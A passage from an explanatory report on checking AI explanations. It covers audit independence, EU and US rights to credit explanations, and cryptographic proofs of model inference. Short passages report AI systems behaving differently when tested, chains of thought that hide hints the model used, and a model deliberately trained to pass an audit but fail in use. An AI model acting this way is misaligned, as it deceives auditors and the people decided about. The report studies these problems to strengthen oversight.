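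An Illinois audit could still cover explanations indirectly. If a developer planned to detect dangerous behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the auditor might ask whether the company had done so. But the auditor could confirm that staff read the text without checking whether the text is faithful. The audit also wouldn't cover a small credit model like the one that might have refused the applicant.

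California's law regulates auditors who assess the controls a company needs to comply with other state laws, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It doesn't require any company to have an audit. From 2029, these auditors must register with a state agency, and the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors. If California later required lenders to have their explanations audited, these rules would apply to the auditors.

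Meanwhile, much of the safety testing of AI models still takes place inside the companies that develop them, as Kumari reported in November 2026.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they test

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Under AB 1405, reasonable payment for an audit doesn't by itself compromise an auditor's independence, but other financial or business ties can. Auditors may not assess their own work or seek a job with the company they are auditing. They may not assign anyone to the audit who held a responsible role in the audited work at that company in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

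Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture could therefore have more to lose from an unwelcome finding than its audit fee, though this doesn't show that it will be lenient. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofit organisations that would use their own money.

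Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where American law limits conflicts of interest and auditors must follow common standards. That is a reasonable model, but AI auditing doesn't yet have equally settled standards. Until it does, who controls publication of an audit may matter as much as who pays the auditor, because other experts can't challenge findings they never see.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a dispute over how much control AI companies should have over evaluators' reports. Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October 2026. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed three days later. Anthropic disputed that this account applied to all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their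 conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Redaction is a particular problem for explanations. The bank's instruction to its chatbot and the lender's list of inputs may both be confidential. If an auditor finds that an explanation omits either, the provider could redact the most important part of the finding as a trade secret. The auditor could still publish the share of explanations that failed and the type of factor they omitted.

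An AI system may respond differently when it is being tested, so even an independent auditor may not see how it usually behaves. Audits should therefore include records from ordinary use wherever possible.

### What a user needs to know about an audit

Suppose the lender announces that an outside auditor checked its explanations and 94% passed. The refused applicant can't tell what that figure means without knowing what the auditor tested. If the auditor only changed the stated reason and checked whether the decision changed, a letter could pass while leaving out the effect of her age. She would also need to know which version of the model the auditor tested, and whether the auditor chose the letters at random or the lender picked them.

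Casper and colleagues conclude that people can't interpret an audit properly unless the auditor discloses its access and methods. AB 1405 will require auditors to describe the limits of their work, including gaps in their access, but only in the report they give to the audited company.

Even well-documented test results may not apply to other settings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, says it is very difficult to ensure that results are very informative beyond the settings tested. An audit of a bank's chatbot in English might reveal little about its explanations in Polish, and a test of single questions might not apply to an hour-long conversation.

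The applicant also can't tell from the 94% figure whether her own letter is among the 6% that failed. The auditor could help by breaking down the result by the reason given. If letters that cited a new account failed one time in five, while those that cited only debts almost never failed, she would know which part of her letter to question first.

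## Legal rights to an explanation and to have it checked

The refused applicant can question her letter without waiting for an audit. If she lives in the EU, she may have a legal right to an explanation from the lender and a right to contest the decision, which obliges the lender to look at it again. Neither right obliges anyone independent to compare the explanation with what the model did, so she depends on a regulator or a court for that.

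### A refused phone contract

The leading European case, C-203/22, began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman known as CK. It did so because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy, and CK wanted to know why. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a solely automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

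The agency sent CK a score and wrote that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), this information suggested that she had very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had complied, even though the agency had told CK nothing more.

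CK sued again, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included the personal data behind her score, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert said, the agency should also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If the list included the data behind each score, CK could look for people whose scores didn't follow from the rule, much as a group of borrowers could by pooling their letters.

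The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether CK was entitled to enough information to verify the agency's account. It reasoned that otherwise any company could give false information and the right would be useless.

### What the Court decided

The Court ruled that a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must therefore be faithful, not just plausible. It must also be concise and easy to understand, and show which of her personal data the company used. A company can't refuse to explain because its system is complex. It also can't just send a complicated formula or describe every step of the calculation, because neither would be intelligible enough.

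The Court added that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. A lender, for example, could tell an applicant, "You would have got the loan with €3,000 less debt." But as Bordt and colleagues showed, a lender can choose among many such statements. Under the judgment, the lender would still have to tell the applicant if it had used her age, but she would have to trust that its list of the data it used was complete.

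The Court gave CK fewer means of verification than the Vienna court had suggested. She can get a copy of her personal data and check it for errors, and the agency must explain why its actual assessment differed from the result it sent her. But the Court didn't entitle her to the formula or to other people's scores. A short explanation in plain language is easier to read than the expert's list would have been, but much harder to check.

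Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exception. A company that wants to withhold information because it contains trade secrets or other people's data must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

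This gives an independent authority or court the evidence, but they might not use it to test the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether an authority or court could use the withheld material to verify the company's account. The judgment requires them to use it to decide what the person may see, but doesn't require them to rerun the calculation. A data protection authority could do so, since the GDPR lets it obtain all the information it needs for its work.

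### What courts and regulators have done since

Austria's data protection authority responded within two weeks with a circular to the financial services industry, warning that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough and that companies had to address the individual case (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). That September, the authority ruled against the credit agency KSV1870 over a refused energy contract and ordered a full explanation within four weeks (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

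A German court went into more detail about what such an explanation should contain. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes a case in which a bank refused a €5,000 loan in 2018. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, had given the applicant a score of 85.96%, which the bank treated as a sign of high risk, although SCHUFA had no record of payment problems. In November 2025, the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA must identify the data it used, rank the factors by their influence and explain how changes to them would alter the score, but may keep its formula secret. The regulator, which had rejected the applicant's complaint in 2020, must now act, though it can choose how. The court gave permission to appeal.

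A ranking of factors is harder to manipulate than a single reason, because the credit bureau SCHUFA can't name only one harmless factor. But different explanation methods can rank the same factors differently, so a regulator should ask how SCHUFA produced the ranking.

A simpler score would avoid much of this difficulty. In April 2025, SCHUFA announced a score that adds up published points for 12 criteria, where earlier versions could use more than 250 factors. A person who knows her own data can calculate this score on her own and compare it with the one SCHUFA reports. This check doesn't show how the lender used the score. The change has not satisfied everyone. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), analysed cases from advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people reported sharp falls in their scores although neither their finances nor their payment behaviour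 had changed, and those who asked why didn't always get specific factors or weights. People go to advice centres when something has gone wrong, so these cases can't show how common the problem is.

Many disputes are about whether an automated decision took place at all, and never reach the quality of the explanation. Lenders often say that a score was only one consideration. In an earlier case from 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The applicant can then demand an explanation from the bureau. But she usually can't see how heavily the lender relied on the score, so it matters who has to prove that.

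In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025), a German regional court presumed that a company relies heavily on a score it pays for, and left it to the other side to disprove this. It also ruled that the explanation must cover the inputs and their weights, and that trade secrecy did not prevent this. Another regional court, LG München II (2025), dismissed a similar claim. It held that merely suspecting the information is incomplete or inaccurate does not entitle a person to more. On that view, the refused applicant would have to accept the lender's account unless she found something like the contradiction in CK's case.

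Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) has also narrowed the right. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court ruled that he was entitled to an explanation because the score could have affected him. In June 2026, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular automated decision about him. A possible effect is not enough. On the same day, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, the court decided that the general economic statistics in a scoring formula are not in themselves personal data. A person may therefore learn what an agency knows about her without getting the other numbers she would need to recalculate her score.

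### Article 86 of the AI Act

If a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of an AI system, the lender can argue that the decision wasn't solely automated, so the GDPR right doesn't apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant for such cases. It lets a person ask what role the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her this right.

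She must ask the lender, which the Act calls the "deployer" because it uses the system. The right covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except safety components of infrastructure such as roads and power supplies. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* names recruitment and creditworthiness assessment among the Annex III uses. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right applies even if a human was involved in the decision.

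In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, so it does not affect Article 86, which is in a different chapter. EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, so on that wording Article 86 already applies.

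A refused applicant may still find Article 86 hard to use. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are among the postponed sections, so the lender can argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk yet. She could reply that lawmakers postponed those sections but not Article 86. The amended text doesn't settle the argument.

The Act's rule for older systems is probably a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was in service before the relevant duties begin, the Act applies to the companies that run it only if they significantly change its design after those duties begin. Read literally, this rule could exempt almost every credit model in use today until at least December 2027, and for longer if the model's design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

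Article 86 gives a person a statement from the deployer but no means of checking it. Under the Omnibus, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination, may be able to check it. They can ask the national authority that supervises AI systems for documents that companies keep under the Act, and the authority can get these from the developer or the lender. If the applicant suspects age discrimination, she could take her case to such a body, but there may be few documents to request until the postponed duties begin.

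Neither law helps the man with the loan much, because the chatbot gave him advice, which is not normally a decision about him. He can ask the bank what personal data it holds, but he probably can't demand the reasons for the recommendation.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law gives a refused borrower a narrower right that doesn't depend on whether a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. It can't just say she failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the regulation says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, so American law also requires faithfulness.

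The duty also applies to algorithmic decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated in 2022 that lenders have no exemption for models too complex to explain. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, which the bureau's guidance only interprets, so it would remain even if the bureau withdrew the guidance.

The commentary doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A stated reason such as "length of residence" can be enough, without a threshold or a weight. This gives her less information to test than the claimant in Wiesbaden was promised. If the lender used a credit report, she can get a free copy and dispute errors in it, but she has no right to inspect the model. The lender's regulator can examine the model, but she can't compel the regulator to do so.

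### One applicant's route through the law

Suppose the refused applicant lives in the EU and suspects that the lender held her age against her. She could proceed as follows.

1. She asks the lender for a copy of her data and whether it relied on a credit bureau's score. If it did, she sends the bureau the same request. They normally have a month to reply. She can test this part herself by comparing the debts and account dates with her own records.
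2. She asks for the logic of the decision, including which data counted most and what change would have led to approval. She also keeps the refusal letter as evidence that there was a particular decision about her. She has to take this explanation on trust.
3. She compares the replies with each other and with the refusal. A contradiction like the one CK found is a good reason to demand more. If everything agrees, she has learned only that the accounts are consistent.
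4. She contests the decision. Where the GDPR permits a solely automated decision because a contract requires it or she consented to it, she can insist on human intervention and put her side of the case. If the lender had overstated her debts by €3,000, it can correct the figure and run the model again. Approval would then support the explanation. Otherwise, this step tests the decision rather than the explanation, and an employee who sees only the same list of reasons may simply repeat it.
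5. She complains to the data protection authority and asks it to compare the explanation with the model's actual inputs, and to have the lender run her case again with a different age. This is the first point at which an outsider could properly test the explanation. The authority might check only that the lender replied in the proper form, so she should make the request explicit.
6. She goes to court, which may appoint an expert, as the court in Vienna did. An expert with the formula and other applicants' results could test whether the explanation describes the rule that the lender applied.

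The last steps can take years. CK waited more than five years after her final ruling in Austria for the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The claimant in Wiesbaden waited more than seven years after the bank's refusal. A lender could replace its model several times in that period, so the applicant should ask the lender in her first letter to keep the model version and inputs it used to refuse her.

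## Cryptographic proof that an explanation came from the model

Even if the lender promises to keep the model it used, the refused applicant can't tell whether the lender later shows a court the same one. Cryptography could commit the lender to one model in advance and let her computer check each explanation against it, without revealing how the model works. The check covers only how the lender produced the explanation, so an honest lender using a poor method can still pass with a poor explanation.

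### Sealing the model and proving a calculation

The lender must first publish a commitment, a short string of characters that it computes from its model. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the lender can't later produce a different model that matches it.

The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, a file that lets someone verify that a calculation on secret data gave a stated result, without seeing the data. The lender's software turns the calculation into a long list of equations, then shows that they all hold by passing checks at random points the lender can't choose. A lender that falsified a step would have a negligible chance of passing.

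*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer whose claims model has passed an audit. The insurer publishes a commitment to that model and sends each customer a proof that the committed model made the decision. Customers can then confirm that the insurer hasn't switched models since the audit, and the model stays private.

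### How ExpProof works

*ExpProof* extends this idea from decisions to explanations. It uses LIME, the method based on altered copies of a case. For a loan, the protocol would work as follows.

1. Before taking applications, the lender publishes one commitment to its model's weights and another to a secret random number. The model's general layout is public, and the lender either publishes the settings for LIME or commits to them too.
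2. The applicant's software sends her details and a random number of its own.
3. The lender's model makes the decision.
4. The lender's software combines the two random numbers and uses the result to generate altered copies of her case, 300 in the main experiments. It runs the model on each copy, fits a weighted sum to the decisions and lists the five features with the largest weights.
5. The software produces a proof that the committed model made her decision and the decisions on all the copies, and that the list of features follows from them.
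6. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitments. It never sees the weights.

LIME's answer depends on which copies it uses, and the random numbers determine those copies. A lender that could choose the numbers might keep drawing new sets until age dropped off the list, so the method gives neither side control of the draw.

The proof also avoids repeating the fitting, which would be slow. LIME looks for the weighted sum with the lowest score, where the score combines errors on the copies with a penalty that discourages using many features. Call the lowest possible score *m*. The lender's software supplies its own score, *p*, and a second number, *d*, which a standard mathematical result guarantees is no higher than *m*. The proof only has to confirm that *p* and *d* are close:

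*p* − *m* ≤ *p* − *d* ≤ *ε*

Here *ε* is a tolerance that everyone knows in advance. If *p* is 0.210 and *d* is 0.208, the lender's fit is within 0.002 of the best one.

The researchers tested the system on three standard income and credit datasets, using a 64-processor server. They also tried BorderLIME, a variant for people whose cases are far from the boundary between approval and refusal. If the model refuses every altered copy of the applicant's case, LIME has no approvals to compare with the refusals. BorderLIME therefore searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model's behaviour there. The table gives averages over 50 cases.

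| Model | Explanation method | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

A few minutes of computing per letter would be practical for a lender, and the applicant would hardly notice the check, but the models tested were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, or several hundred weights, and each random forest (a set of decision trees whose outputs are combined) had five or six trees. The neural networks also lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy because the proof software requires whole numbers instead of decimals.

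### What the applicant would know

If her software accepts the proof, she knows that the committed model refuses an application with the details she can see, and that LIME, run on that model with the agreed settings, gives the reasons in her letter. This rules out the trick in Le Merrer and Trédan's bouncer problem, where the provider decides with one model and explains the decision with another.

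She still doesn't know whether the reasons describe the model well. The proof confirms that the weighted sum is close to the best one for those 300 copies, but even the best one may be wrong about many similar applicants. The lender could also choose settings that hide a reason. If her age had the sixth-largest weight, limiting the list to five reasons would leave it out, and the proof would still be valid. Someone other than the lender should therefore choose the settings, or at least approve them before anyone applies.

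The proof doesn't show that the inputs are true either. If the lender's records overstate her debts by €3,000, the refusal can be wrong even if the calculation is correct. But unlike an ordinary letter, ExpProof requires the lender to show her every input, because her software needs them all to check the proof, so she would see whether her age was included. If one of the inputs is a credit bureau's score, the proof doesn't show how the bureau calculated it.

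*ExpProof* leaves the problem of models trained to give innocent-looking reasons to a different kind of proof, one that covers the training itself.

### Proofs for language models

Language models have billions of weights, and until recently proving that a model produced even a short answer was very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights.

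In November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a much faster prototype it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion for each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one graphics processor.

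*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another new system, tested on models with about 30 billion weights. The table compares the three systems. The teams used different hardware and proved somewhat different things, so the figures give only a rough idea of scale.

| System | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify | Keeps the weights secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | 183 KB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
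| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | 17 to 21 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |

Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. Sable therefore suits open-weight models.

Neither new system is ready for an ordinary chatbot. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens of text, which the man's questions and the bank's instructions could easily exceed. It also needs 72 to 94 times as much graphics processor time as running the model. By default, Solberg writes, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token the model ranks as most likely to come next. An optional mode checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Solberg built a rival system and has a reason to stress such limits, but this one matters to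 anyone who assumes that a proof covers the whole reply.

These systems prove calculations on whole numbers, but commercial chatbots use rounded decimals, so the prover has to work with a converted copy of the model. The copy doesn't always behave like the original. Sable's copy of the 32-billion-weight model agreed with the original on the top-ranked token in 86.3% of positions. Unless the provider serves the copy to its users, it may be unable to prove an answer that its model really gave.

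*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random samples of the original calculation instead. With the default settings, however, a provider could get just under half of the computing work wrong and still pass. Song considers this acceptable because the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect nearly all of the work. In the preprint, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took about seven and a half minutes, so the method is far from handling a leading chatbot.

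Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

### A genuine explanation can still be unfaithful

None of these language model systems runs an explanation method such as LIME. LIME would multiply the proving time because it requires hundreds of model runs. At FlashProve's speed, proving 300 runs of 1,024 tokens each would take about 47 minutes.

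They could instead prove that the model wrote its own explanation. Suppose the man asks why he should save, and the chatbot's reply about the repayment charge comes with a valid proof. He would know that the committed model produced that sentence and that nobody at the bank edited it, but not whether the charge affected the advice. In the hint tests, the models themselves wrote the chains of thought that left out the hint, so a provider could have attached a valid proof to each one.

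In Song's design, the provider commits to its hidden instructions along with the model, so the bank could no longer secretly give its chatbot different instructions for one customer. But the man still couldn't read the instructions, because the proof is meant to keep them secret. Song's first version also doesn't cover text from other models, such as the summaries that several providers show users in place of the chain of thought.

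Proofs would be more useful to the man for testing the chatbot. When he compares its advice with and without the charge, an overnight update can spoil the result. If every answer came with a proof tied to the same commitment, he could rule out such an update. Auditors have the same need on a larger scale. According to Infobae, evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that the model they test is the one the public gets.

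### Attested hardware

A provider can avoid most of the extra computation by running the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer designed to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on current chips. In a process called attestation, the hardware records a fingerprint of the software when it starts and signs the record with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user's software then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.

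Because the model runs normally, the overhead is small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports less than 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. The lender could run LIME in the same environment, and its 300 runs would have little overhead compared with an ordinary machine.

With attestation, the applicant would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which she doesn't have to do with a zero-knowledge proof. Song says that attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the protection declared for NVIDIA's H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. If the lender, whom the applicant distrusts, keeps the server in its own building, it is the party best placed to attempt such an attack.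 For most lenders that would be a lot of trouble to hide one factor, so attestation would still make cheating much harder.

Attested hardware is much closer to use in chatbots than proofs are, because cloud companies already rent it out. But a signed fingerprint is useful to a user only if somebody has examined the program it identifies. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit in this hardware and publishing the results in a public registry, where users could confirm that they are using the audited model. Its prototype ran standard tests on Llama 3.1.

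### Checking that everyone gets the same model

A commitment ties the lender to one model, but the mathematics doesn't prevent the lender from making a second commitment and giving that one to applicants over 60. Each applicant's proof would still be valid. To prevent this, a regulator or an auditor would have to keep a public register with one current commitment for each service and the dates of any changes. The applicant's software would have to look up the commitment there instead of accepting the one the lender sends.

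Borrowers could help with this by comparing commitments. They would need to share only the string and the date, which reveal nothing about their finances. Two different strings on the same day wouldn't prove discrimination, since the lender may be trying out an update, but they would justify asking the lender for a reason. With FlashProve, one commitment covers only about 16 million requests, so the string must also change from time to time even if the model doesn't. Somebody would then have to confirm that the new commitment contains the same model.

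The regulator would also have to insist on a proof for every decision. If applicants got one only on request, the lender could use the committed model for those who asked and another model for everyone else.

Finally, someone has to check whether the committed model is any good. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that the user's software accepts a proof if some set of weights matches the commitment and produces the stated output from the stated input, however bad those weights are. An auditor could test the model before approving its commitment, but Luck and colleagues show that a provider can still cheat if it knows the test data in advance. They tampered with the training data to build a model that scored over 99% on the audit's cases and below 30% on new cases of the same kind. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly open to such attacks. Their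 remedy is to test the model on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. In practice, the auditor should wait until the lender has published its commitment, then draw new cases that the lender has never seen.
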